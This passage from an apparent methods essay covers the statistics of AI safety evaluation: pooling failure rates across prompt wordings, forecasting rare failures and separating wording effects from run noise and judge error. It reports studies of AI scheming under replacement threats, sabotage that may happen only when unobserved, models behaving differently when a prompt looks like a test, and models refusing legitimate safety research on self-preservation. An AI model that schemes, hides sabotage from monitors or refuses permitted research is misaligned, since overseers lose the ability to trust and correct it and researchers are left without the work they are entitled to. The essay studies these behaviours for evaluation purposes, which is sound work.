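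Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, apply this formula to correct answers to reworded questions. They compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy over wordings differed by at most 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model scored higher when one correct answer in five wordings was enough, and the other scored higher when all five had to be correct. Two models can therefore have the same average accuracy even though one model's failures are concentrated in a few items and the other's are spread over many.

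The formula works only for $k$ up to $m$. Predicting the result for more wordings requires an assumption about how failure probabilities vary from request to request. If $p$ is the share of wordings under which a request fails, the expected union rate for $k$ wordings is

$$U_k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a beta distribution to $p$ for repeated attempts at the same prompt. The same calculation works for wordings. With a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, the expectation becomes

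$$U_k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Suppose $p$ follows Beta(0.5, 4.5), so that its mean is 10% but most requests fail rarely and a few fail often. Five wordings then give a union rate of 1 − (0.900 × 0.917 × 0.929 × 0.938 × 0.944), or about 32%. If every request instead had the same 10% chance of failing under each wording, independently, the rate would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The first figure is lower because more of the failures fall on the same requests. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern, observing union rates of 12–28% where independent failures would have produced 26–58%.

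Extrapolation is much less reliable. The table adds a third possibility, in which 45% of requests each fail under about 22% of wordings and the rest never fail.

| Number of wordings | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 45% of requests can fail, the rest never do | Every request fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 32% | 32% | 41% |
| 10 | 45% | 41% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | 45% | almost 100% |

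An evaluator with 100 requests and five wordings could hardly tell the first two distributions apart. The expected number of requests with no failures is the same under both, and the expected numbers with one, two or more failures differ by fewer than three requests. Yet at 100 wordings, the expected union rate is 80% under one distribution and 45% under the other.

The predictions diverge because the beta distribution includes many requests whose failure rates are just above zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for large $k$, the share of items without a hit after $k$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ controls the shape of the distribution near zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, testing four times as many wordings roughly halves the share of requests that still look safe. Small tests provide little information about this part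 of the distribution. A request that fails under 10% of wordings has a 59% chance of passing five. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also warns that prompts with identical failure counts can have different underlying failure probabilities.

Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They caution that a fitted beta distribution may still differ from the true one. Their method also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

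### Mean, upper quantile or worst case

Which summary is right depends on how failures lead to harm. If every failure does about the same limited damage, total harm depends on the mean failure probability, regardless of whether a few wordings or many cause the failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, predicts the number of failures by multiplying this mean by the number of queries.

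The mean has to reflect the prompts that people actually send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54% of the same cases. Prompts chosen for their difficulty were therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see a failure. The simulation also made large errors, underestimating the frequency of one behaviour by a factor of 21.

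An upper quantile is more useful when someone will use a single wording many times. A company that builds a product on a language model may write one template and send it with every customer's request. A good average across templates doesn't help a company whose own template is bad, so the evaluator could report the failure rate that 95% of templates stay below. In the distribution fitted to the six paraphrases of the invoice scenario, this rate is about 33%, compared with a mean of 13.5%. The upper end of a prediction interval serves a similar purpose and also allows for uncertainty about the distribution. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, reports both the 95th percentile of risk across prompts and the average of the worst 5%, which shows how bad the results are beyond the cutoff.

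The worst case is the right target when an attacker can search for a wording and one success would cause severe, irreversible harm. But the failure rate of the worst wording depends on how many wordings are searched. Under the distribution fitted to the six paraphrases, the worst of 100 wordings would typically fail about half the time and the worst of 10,000 about three-quarters of the time. With further searching, the rate would approach 100%. Evaluators who report a worst case should therefore also report how many wordings they searched and how they chose them.

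The worst wording can be chosen once for the whole test set or separately for each item. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) took the lowest of 11 scores for each query before averaging, which corresponds to a union rate. This per-item measure describes an attacker who can adapt the wording to each request, while the worst single wording describes one who has to use the same wording every time.

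A test with no failures supports only modest claims about rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million prompts. Five paraphrases of the same request also provide less evidence than five independent prompts.

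### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even very large simulations can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods on small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for that search. The other method extrapolates from the model's internal activity. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

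Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test set. They estimate the probability $p$ that each query produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten.

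They also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The bell curve's forecasts of the share of queries above a danger threshold were wrong by a factor of at least 2,000 on average, compared with six or seven for the straight line. The random-effects model also fits a bell curve to all the data, although on the log-odds scale. It may describe typical wordings well and still be badly wrong about the worst one in 10,000.

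Angell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to rewordings. They had another model write 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around safeguards, and found that the probability of a harmful response could change by several orders of magnitude. They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the chance that at least one of $n$ new ones would exceed a risk threshold $t$. If $F(t)$ is the share of rewrites at or below the threshold, that chance is $1-F(t)^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the rewrites were split at random, so the same requests appeared in both the 30% and the test data. The test therefore only covered predicting risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

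These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that some hold the prompt fixed and vary the random sampling, while others vary the prompt and make the model deterministic. All of them also depend on the range of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but note that real attackers may adapt.

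In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare behaviours, such as extremely long responses, in 12 models. They worked in stages, finding a moderately extreme level of behaviour, sampling more prompts beyond it, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. The estimates varied substantially across the artificial prompt distributions they built, even for the same model. They therefore treat a tail probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

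## The view that large variation leaves no single disposition to estimate

An average over wordings, like a tail probability, depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. Some critics of pooling argue further that when a model behaves very differently under different kinds of prompt, it has several tendencies, and an average describes none of them.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how often models resist sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. On 70 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 resisted in 57% of its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42%. When the same questions were open-ended, the figures were 60% and 75%. Both models average 58.6% across the two formats. That average summarizes GPT-5.2 fairly, but Opus 4.6 did not score near it in either format. It also hides that GPT-5.2 did better on the multiple-choice questions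 and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones.

### Apples and oranges

Critics have made the same complaint about meta-analysis for decades. In 1978 the psychologist Hans Eysenck called meta-analysis "mega-silliness" because it combined results from dissimilar studies. If a drug helps children and harms adults, averaging trials of both could make the drug appear to have no effect.

Medical guidance addresses this concern. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn that results can be very misleading if reviewers have not formulated their question carefully. *GRADE guidelines*, a guide to rating medical evidence, advises reviewers to lower their rating when results differ widely for no known reason, particularly if some studies find a substantial benefit and others find none or find harm. An extract in MAGICapp's *How to rate Inconsistency* says reviewers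 should combine results only if the true effect is plausibly similar across the whole range of patients and treatments.

*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, gives the usual reply that meta-analysis would be impossible if the studies had to be perfectly similar. In its example, reviewers studying remote care for chronic disease could combine trials on diabetes with trials on lung disease to estimate the general benefit of remote care, then check whether the benefit differs between the two diseases.

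Whether an average makes sense therefore depends on the question. In the invoice example, the mean failure rate of 13.5% can predict total failures across many users, even if no single wording fails at exactly that rate. But it is of little use to a company that uses only one template.

### Six models in four setups

In the main experiment, Gringras collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise one or more calls to a model. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split each question into parts, answer each separately and combine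 the answers.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. On sycophancy alone, the average change under map-reduce was only +0.4 points, but results varied widely among the five models with valid sycophancy data.

| Model | Resisted sycophancy, direct | Resisted sycophancy, map-reduce | Change in points |
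|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |

A random-effects analysis that treated each model as a study would estimate the standard deviation of the true changes at about 13 points. The prediction interval for a sixth model would run from roughly −43 to +44 points, so a developer could not tell whether map-reduce would make a new model more or less sycophantic.

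These opposite changes are a strong argument against averaging over models, but an evaluator who pools wordings for one model doesn't do that. The critics' case depends on large changes within a single model. Gringras found some of these too, such as a 47.5-point difference in DeepSeek's truthfulness score between its best and worst setups.

Some of the variation within models comes from the measurement. In a separate test of 220 matched questions on five models, open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher than multiple-choice scores for bias, 5.7 higher for truthfulness and 19.6 higher for sycophancy. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, they were 9.2 points lower. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine differences in behaviour with differences in scoring. Choosing an option is also a different task from composing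 an answer. Under Messing's rule that variants must share an answer format, the two versions would not be variants of the same item and should not have been pooled.

The cause of the map-reduce losses is also partly known. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts seldom included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of the five models recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

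### What a low reliability coefficient means

Gringras also tested whether a composite score over all the benchmarks and setups would be reliable. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates how far the differences between models would persist if the evaluator had chosen other benchmarks and setups. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that such an uncertain composite should not be the basis for deciding whether to release a model.

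That conclusion is reasonable, but the coefficient is weak evidence that models lack general dispositions. Gringras calculated it from only five models, and it rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The coefficient is also low whenever the models are similar to each other. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between the models' underlying averages and an error of about 4.5 points in each composite. If the models had differed three times as much, the same error would have given a coefficient of 0.75. The composite also combines four different safety properties, which is much further from Eysenck's ideal than combining paraphrases of one request.

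A small 2026 project in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested changes closer to ordinary rewording. The participants took a few prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, and had GPT-4o-mini generate 26 variations that changed features such as formatting, spelling, tone and framing. Across 14 models, more capable models were not steadier and deeper changes did not have larger effects, though the participants had expected both. The clearest effect was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic, mainly the less capable ones. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's behaviour also differed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt.

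The project had only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four runs of each variation. A model's honesty score under one variation came from just eight yes-or-no labels, so its standard error could be as high as 18 percentage points. With so many comparisons, the effect of hypothetical framing could also be a coincidence. Even if the inconsistency is real, it does not count against pooling, because random effects are meant to represent unpredictable differences.

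### Scenarios that change what the model is asked to do

Tests of sabotage and scheming often vary the whole situation, not just its phrasing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They varied the aim of the research, the type of task, whether the research would change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. They found no confirmed sabotage in any condition. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms.

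Refusals varied much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research on topics such as reducing models' self-preservation, but refused much less often when the research was ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. Whether the research would change the model itself made no overall difference. An overall refusal rate for either model would therefore depend mostly on the mix of research topics the evaluator chose.

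Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, so the absence of sabotage may not be the stable disposition it looks like. When asked, the Claude models could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. If a model sabotages research only in a condition nobody tested, an average over the tested conditions cannot reveal that tendency.

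In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. They built 400 scenarios in which an AI agent could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal at odds with its assigned task. They varied four factors: an explicit long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of being replaced, hints about how to pursue the goal, and monitoring. With every factor off, 22–32% of runs involved scheming, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit goal raised the rate to 74% for OpenAI's o1 and 81% for Qwen3-8B.

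These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during a trial run. Their automated monitor may also overcount scheming. On a sample of runs that people had labelled, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and its recall was 100%. This combination is possible only if the monitor labelled every run in the sample as scheming, so the check does not show how well it recognises innocent behaviour. But even if 17% of its scheming labels were wrong, the rates with an explicit goal would still be above 60%.

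An agent that invents a hidden goal is doing something different from one that pursues a goal given in its instructions. Averaging the two conditions would combine answers to two separate questions, which is the problem described in the apples-and-oranges complaint.

### Known differences as moderators

Advocates of pooling can accept most of this and keep their method. A feature that changes the result in a systematic way is called a moderator. The analyst can include it in the model instead of leaving its effect in the random variation, a technique known as meta-regression. For a feature $x_i$ that is 1 if wording $i$ has it and 0 if not, the model for the observed log-odds becomes

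$$y_i = \mu + \beta x_i + \delta_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{var}(\delta_i) = \tau^2_{\text{res}}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of the feature, and $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$ is the variance between wordings that remains after allowing for it.

Suppose wordings A, B and C of the invoice scenario ask the assistant for a full summary of the day's work, and D, E and F ask for a brief one. The assistant left out its mistake in 2, 5 and 8 runs out of 100 under the first three wordings and in 12, 20 and 31 under the others. Meta-regression gives median rates of 5.0% for full summaries and 20.4% for brief ones. The earlier pooled median of 10.8% describes both poorly. Accounting for summary length reduces the standard deviation between wordings from 0.86 to 0.50 on the log-odds scale, so length would explain about two-thirds of the variance.

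Six wordings are too few to establish that brief summaries affect the odds of a bad outcome. The odds are 4.8 times higher for brief summaries, but the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to about 20. A feature with no effect would still separate the three lowest rates from the three highest one time in ten. An evaluator who tried ten such features after seeing the results should expect about one of them to separate the rates this way by chance.

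For this reason, *GRADE guidelines* recommends testing a few hypotheses chosen in advance, and rates a subgroup effect as more credible if researchers predicted its direction. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, also requires a formal test of the difference between subgroups, because a significant effect in one subgroup and not in another does not show that the effects differ.

Once a model includes moderators, its random effects represent only the differences between wordings that nobody could have told apart in advance. The model therefore assumes that wordings are exchangeable within each condition. In a multilevel model with many items, the moderator is a fixed effect alongside the random effects for items and wordings.

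### Evaluation framing as a moderator

Whether a prompt looks like a test is an obvious candidate moderator, because safety evaluations are meant to predict behaviour outside tests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, a pilot study from May 2026, used 20 requests, including harmful, borderline and harmless ones. Each request had two paraphrases and three possible introductions, which described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a user's message in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Each model responded seven times to every combination.

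The analysis fitted a logistic model with the introduction as a moderator:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_E E + \beta_D D + \beta_R R.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a refusal, $E$ and $D$ mark the evaluation and deployment introductions, and $R$ marks the second paraphrase. OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 47.5% of standalone requests, or odds of 0.90. Its $\beta_E$ was 0.48, which multiplies the odds by 1.6 and gives a refusal rate of 59%. Its $\beta_D$ was 0.30, which gives a rate of 55%.

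The other models reacted in the opposite direction. The table shows how many points higher each rate was with the evaluation introduction than with the deployment one.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −15.0 | +12.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |

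A single framing effect for all five models would be misleading, so the statistical model needs a separate framing coefficient for each. The table also shows why Cochrane's rule matters. The change in refusals was significant for Mistral (p = 0.003) but not quite for Phi (p = 0.054), which does not show that framing affects Mistral but not Phi. The study instead tested the other four models' framing effects directly against OLMo's, and all four differed significantly for refusals.

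The contrast in harmful compliance depends on the judge. With a second judge, Llama Guard, only Llama-3.1-8B still differed significantly from OLMo. The pilot also estimated the effect of each framing from only one wording of the introduction. The evaluation introduction mentioned safety as well as testing, so models may have reacted to the word "safety" rather than to being tested.

A better design would use perhaps ten introductions that describe a test and ten that describe real use. The analysis would treat the type of introduction as the moderator and differences among introductions of the same type as random effects. If results differed as much between two evaluation introductions as between evaluation and deployment introductions, there would be little reason to treat evaluation framing as a separate condition. The pilot postponed a similar comparison between the effects of framing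 and paraphrase.

### A disposition as a profile

The objection has less force if a model's disposition can be a profile, meaning a list of rates for different conditions, instead of a single number. People's dispositions can also vary by situation. Someone can be talkative with friends and quiet in meetings, and both are facts about that person's character. Gringras proposes reporting results as a profile, in a matrix with a row for each safety property, a column for each setup and no overall score.

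The objection mostly does not apply to a profile of rates, because each rate describes a situation that can occur. Evaluators still need to pool results from several wordings to estimate each rate. If those results vary widely even within one condition, a critic could divide the condition again, and eventually every prompt would have its own disposition. Such a profile would be accurate, but evaluators could not use it to predict behaviour on a new prompt. It is more useful to stop dividing when no further feature predicts the differences, and to report the remaining spread with a prediction interval. A wide interval means that the model's behaviour in that condition is hard to predict.

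Profiles also require many more measurements as factors are added. The four factors in SchemeArena have two, two, three and three levels, which makes 36 combinations. Ruan and colleagues tested seven main setups, one of them with two kinds of monitoring. Estimating the rest would require assumptions about how the factors combine. Their effects are not additive, since pressure increased scheming on its own but added little when the agent already had an explicit goal.

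An average over the profile is still meaningful if the evaluator knows how common each condition is. If condition $c$ has rate $p_c$ and makes up a share $w_c$ of real use, the overall rate is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_c w_c\, p_c.$$

Suppose an agent schemes in 25% of runs without an explicit long-term goal and in 75% of runs with one. If 5% of real tasks include such a goal, the overall rate is 27.5%. If half of them do, it is 50%. An evaluator who runs equal numbers of tests with and without the goal will report a mean of 50% in either case. When the share of each kind of task is unknown and the rates differ enough to affect a decision, the evaluator should withhold the mean and publish the separate rates, so that users can apply their own weights.

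Evaluators should also not report a mean when the conditions measure different things, even if they know how often each condition occurs in use. Knowing how often people ask multiple-choice questions would not make Opus 4.6's 42% and 75% comparable, because the two figures come from different tasks and scoring methods. And developers should not base a release decision on the mean if the model is acceptable in one condition and dangerous in another, since they may be able to release it for the first use only.

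The analysis is still useful without a mean. *The Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2022*, in its handbook for reviews of diet research, describes the most important goal of a meta-analysis as identifying variation and patterns in the results, not calculating an average. For a safety evaluation, those patterns include which conditions raise the rate of misbehaviour and how much that rate still varies between wordings within each condition.

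## Telling wording effects from random runs and judge errors

Pooling is worth the effort only if a model's behaviour really changes with the wording, which an evaluator has to infer from labels. A label can differ between two wordings because the wording changed the model's behaviour, because the model happened to produce a different response on that run, or because the judge mislabelled one of the responses.

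Chance can look like a strong wording effect. Suppose a model complies with each of 100 harmful requests in 20% of runs, whatever the wording. If an evaluator runs five wordings once each, the model will comply under some wordings but not others on about 67% of the requests. The highest and lowest overall compliance rates among the five wordings will typically differ by about 9 percentage points.

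### A design that separates the three sources

Running each wording at least twice separates wording from chance. For one request, let $p_v$ and $p_w$ be the true rates of harmful responses under two wordings. Two runs of the first wording get different labels with probability $2p_v(1-p_v)$, and one run of each wording gets different labels with probability $p_v(1-p_w)+p_w(1-p_v)$. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two wordings from the disagreement between them leaves

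$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = (p_v - p_w)^2.$$

Suppose that, over many requests, two runs of the same wording disagree 10% of the time and runs of different wordings disagree 16% of the time. The excess is 0.06, so a request's true rates under two wordings typically differ by about $\sqrt{0.06}$, or 24 percentage points. With one run per wording, the evaluator would know only the 16% figure, and random variation between runs could explain all of it.

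To separate out the judge as well, several judges have to label the same responses. The earlier model for items and templates then needs four more terms. If $p$ is the probability that judge $j$ labels run $k$ of item $i$ in wording $v$ as harmful,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_i + b_v + c_{iv} + r_{ivk} + g_j + q_{ij} + h_{vj}.$$

The run effect $r_{ivk}$ is specific to one response and is identified by what the judges' labels for that response have in common. The term $g_j$ is a judge's overall strictness, $q_{ij}$ is its extra strictness on one item, and $h_{vj}$ is its extra strictness towards responses to one wording. With 50 requests, five wordings, four runs and three judges, the evaluator collects 1,000 responses and 3,000 labels. Adding judges requires no further calls to the tested model.

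The term $h_{vj}$ is the most problematic because, with a single judge, it cannot be separated from the wording effect $b_v$ using the labels. Messing analyses one layer at a time, either the tested model or the judge, so his framework does not estimate this interaction.

### Refusals that flip without rewording

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much responses varied between runs when the wording was fixed. Four open models each received 876 harmful requests, each in a single wording, and ran every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label over their 20 runs, depending on the model. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at a single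 temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

These figures are a baseline for studies of wording. If an evaluator tried five wordings once each on Llama 3.1 at temperature 0.7 and 17% of these requests flipped, that rate would be no higher than reruns of a single wording produce.

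Larsen found flips at temperature 0, but Zhou and colleagues saw no request turn from safe to unsafe when they repeated prompts at that setting. These results can both hold because the studies tested different models, and Zhou and colleagues counted only changes from safe to unsafe, while Larsen counted any change among three labels. Many of his flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When he counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

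Some flips come from the judge. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses too, and kept only the responses both judges agreed on. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so he concludes that judge noise explains at most about a third of the flips. The true share could be higher, because two judges can make the same mistake on the same response. The judges were consistent on identical text, however. When Llama 3.1 8B gave the same response to a prompt on every seed, the label changed in only 0.2% of cases.

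Larsen also found that a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.4% of requests. When the temperature was fixed and the majority label came from five seeds, agreement ranged from 94.2% at temperature 1 to 97.7% at temperature 0. The majority label is a questionable standard for safety, since a request is still labeled a refusal if the model gives harmful help in 30% of runs.

Errors in opposite directions cancel, so with 92.4% agreement the overall rate can be wrong by less than 7.6 points. If single runs depart from the majority on 7.6% of requests, run-to-run noise contributes a standard error of at most about 0.9 points to a rate over 876 requests. One run per request is therefore adequate for estimating the average rate on a large benchmark, but not for identifying which requests are safe or measuring how much wording matters to each of them.

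### Fixed responses, twelve judge prompts

A judge's instructions can also be worded in different ways. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 different prompts. Six prompts asked the judge to assess each claim in the response separately, and the other six asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm.

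DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt, even though the responses being judged were the same. Most of this variation came from ordinary rewording, since the rate moved by up to 20.1 points among three judge prompts with the same structure and the same kind of framing.

GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Zhang's published rates imply a standard deviation across judge prompts of about 8.8 points for DeepSeek and 0.7 points for GPT-4.1. The standard error from sampling only 400 requests is about 2.2 points for DeepSeek and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. The judge's wording was therefore the main source of uncertainty for DeepSeek and a minor one for GPT-4.1.

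Copyright requests could account for about 10 points of the 12-point swing in the average harmful rate over all six models. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across judge prompts, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright was also the least stable category in Larsen's study, where 89% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 matching labels in 20 runs, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Both results suggest an unclear boundary between harmful and acceptable responses to copyright requests, more than a general weakness of judges.

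A strict or lenient judge prompt can also create or hide a wording effect. Suppose one wording of a request produces clearly harmful responses 5% of the time and borderline ones another 5%, while a second wording produces them 5% and 25% of the time. If the judge counts borderline responses as harmful, it will report rates of 10% and 30%. If it doesn't, it will report 5% for both, and the evaluator will conclude that the wording makes no difference.

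Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate. It also used one response per request and judged each response once under each prompt.

### Large and small effects of judge wording

Messing's AILuminate analysis seems to point the other way. Three judge models labelled 141 fixed prompt-response pairs under five wordings of the judge's instructions, at three temperatures and with eight repeats. The analysis attributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score to the wording of the instructions, 43.8% to the choice of judge, and 12.4% to differences in how the instructions affected each judge.

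The 0.5% covers only the part of the wording effect that all three judges share. If a new phrasing makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the two shifts cancel in that figure and appear in the 12.4%. Zhang's main experiment had a single judge, so its swings combine the shared effect with that judge's own reaction. Both affect any single-judge evaluation, so the 0.5% alone does not justify ignoring the judge's instructions.

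Messing's responses were also different, with 94% safe and an even spread over 12 hazard categories, so no category could dominate as copyright does in HarmBench. Judge wording would have had little effect in Zhang's experiment too for a model like GPT-4.1, which has few disputed responses. A language model wrote Messing's five wordings as paraphrases, which he thinks probably understate how much prompts written by researchers would vary.

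As with prompt shares in accuracy tests, the figures also depend on whether they describe a single label or an average. For a single label in Messing's data, judges' disagreement over particular items accounts for 43.9% of the variance, and their overall strictness for about 1% at most. Averaging over 141 items largely cancels those disagreements, but a judge's overall strictness affects every item, so it dominates the average score. The figures also depend on which models are compared. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the judge's apparent share of variance rose when the comparison included only safety-trained models, which differed less from each other.

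### Paraphrases against plain reruns

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) directly compared paraphrasing the judge's instructions with asking the judge again, a comparison not available from Zhang's swings or Messing's shares. They gave five judge models an original prompt and four paraphrases for tasks such as rating dialogue and checking answers against a source. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

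When Subasic and colleagues ran an unchanged prompt five times with the temperature near zero, kappa was 0.89. Across the five paraphrases, the average kappa was 0.40 (the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24). Randomness between runs cannot explain a drop that large. But when they reran the unchanged prompt at temperature 0.7, kappa was only 0.39. An evaluator who tested each paraphrase once at that temperature could mistake randomness for an effect of wording.

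Human annotators who received the same paraphrased instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. Subasic and colleagues say they normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. Since kappa can be negative, this may make people look more consistent than the judges.

Disagreement over individual labels did not always affect the conclusions. On three datasets with human ratings, the best paraphrase improved correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original prompt. The ranking of four tested models never changed on one dialogue task, but when judges checked factual answers, models changed rank in 43% of comparisons between prompts. The tasks did not include safety classification, where the effects may differ in size.

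Subasic and colleagues recommend using the label that more than half of the paraphrases produce. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.63, from 0.54 for a plain average. But the rule leaves a response unlabelled when no label has a majority, so part of the gain may come from dropping the hardest cases. A safety evaluator needs to keep those cases, because they are often the borderline responses that decide the result. Subasic and colleagues also did not test whether five runs of a single prompt would have helped as much.

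### Statistical models of graders

Low agreement between judges can mean that they label at random, or that they consistently apply different standards. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian models that separate the two. These predict each score from the grader, the tested model and the item. They treat graders as draws from two populations, human and automated, and estimate both the typical gap between the populations and how far each grader departs from its own group.

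Interaction terms represent particular biases. A term for each pairing of grader and tested model can show whether a judge favours responses from its own model family. The $h_{vj}$ in the crossed design is the same kind of term for each pairing of grader and wording. Adding response length as a predictor is useful for prompt variants because a paraphrase may draw longer responses without changing their substance, and the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that judges sometimes prefer longer outputs.

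In one of Dubois and colleagues' simulated examples, agreement between human and automated graders was worse than chance. In the fitted model, this was mostly because people gave higher scores throughout, and agreement rose substantially once the analysis removed each grader's average strictness. Because the data were simulated, the example demonstrates the method and is not evidence about real judges. Removing differences in strictness also doesn't show which level is right.

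### Shared errors

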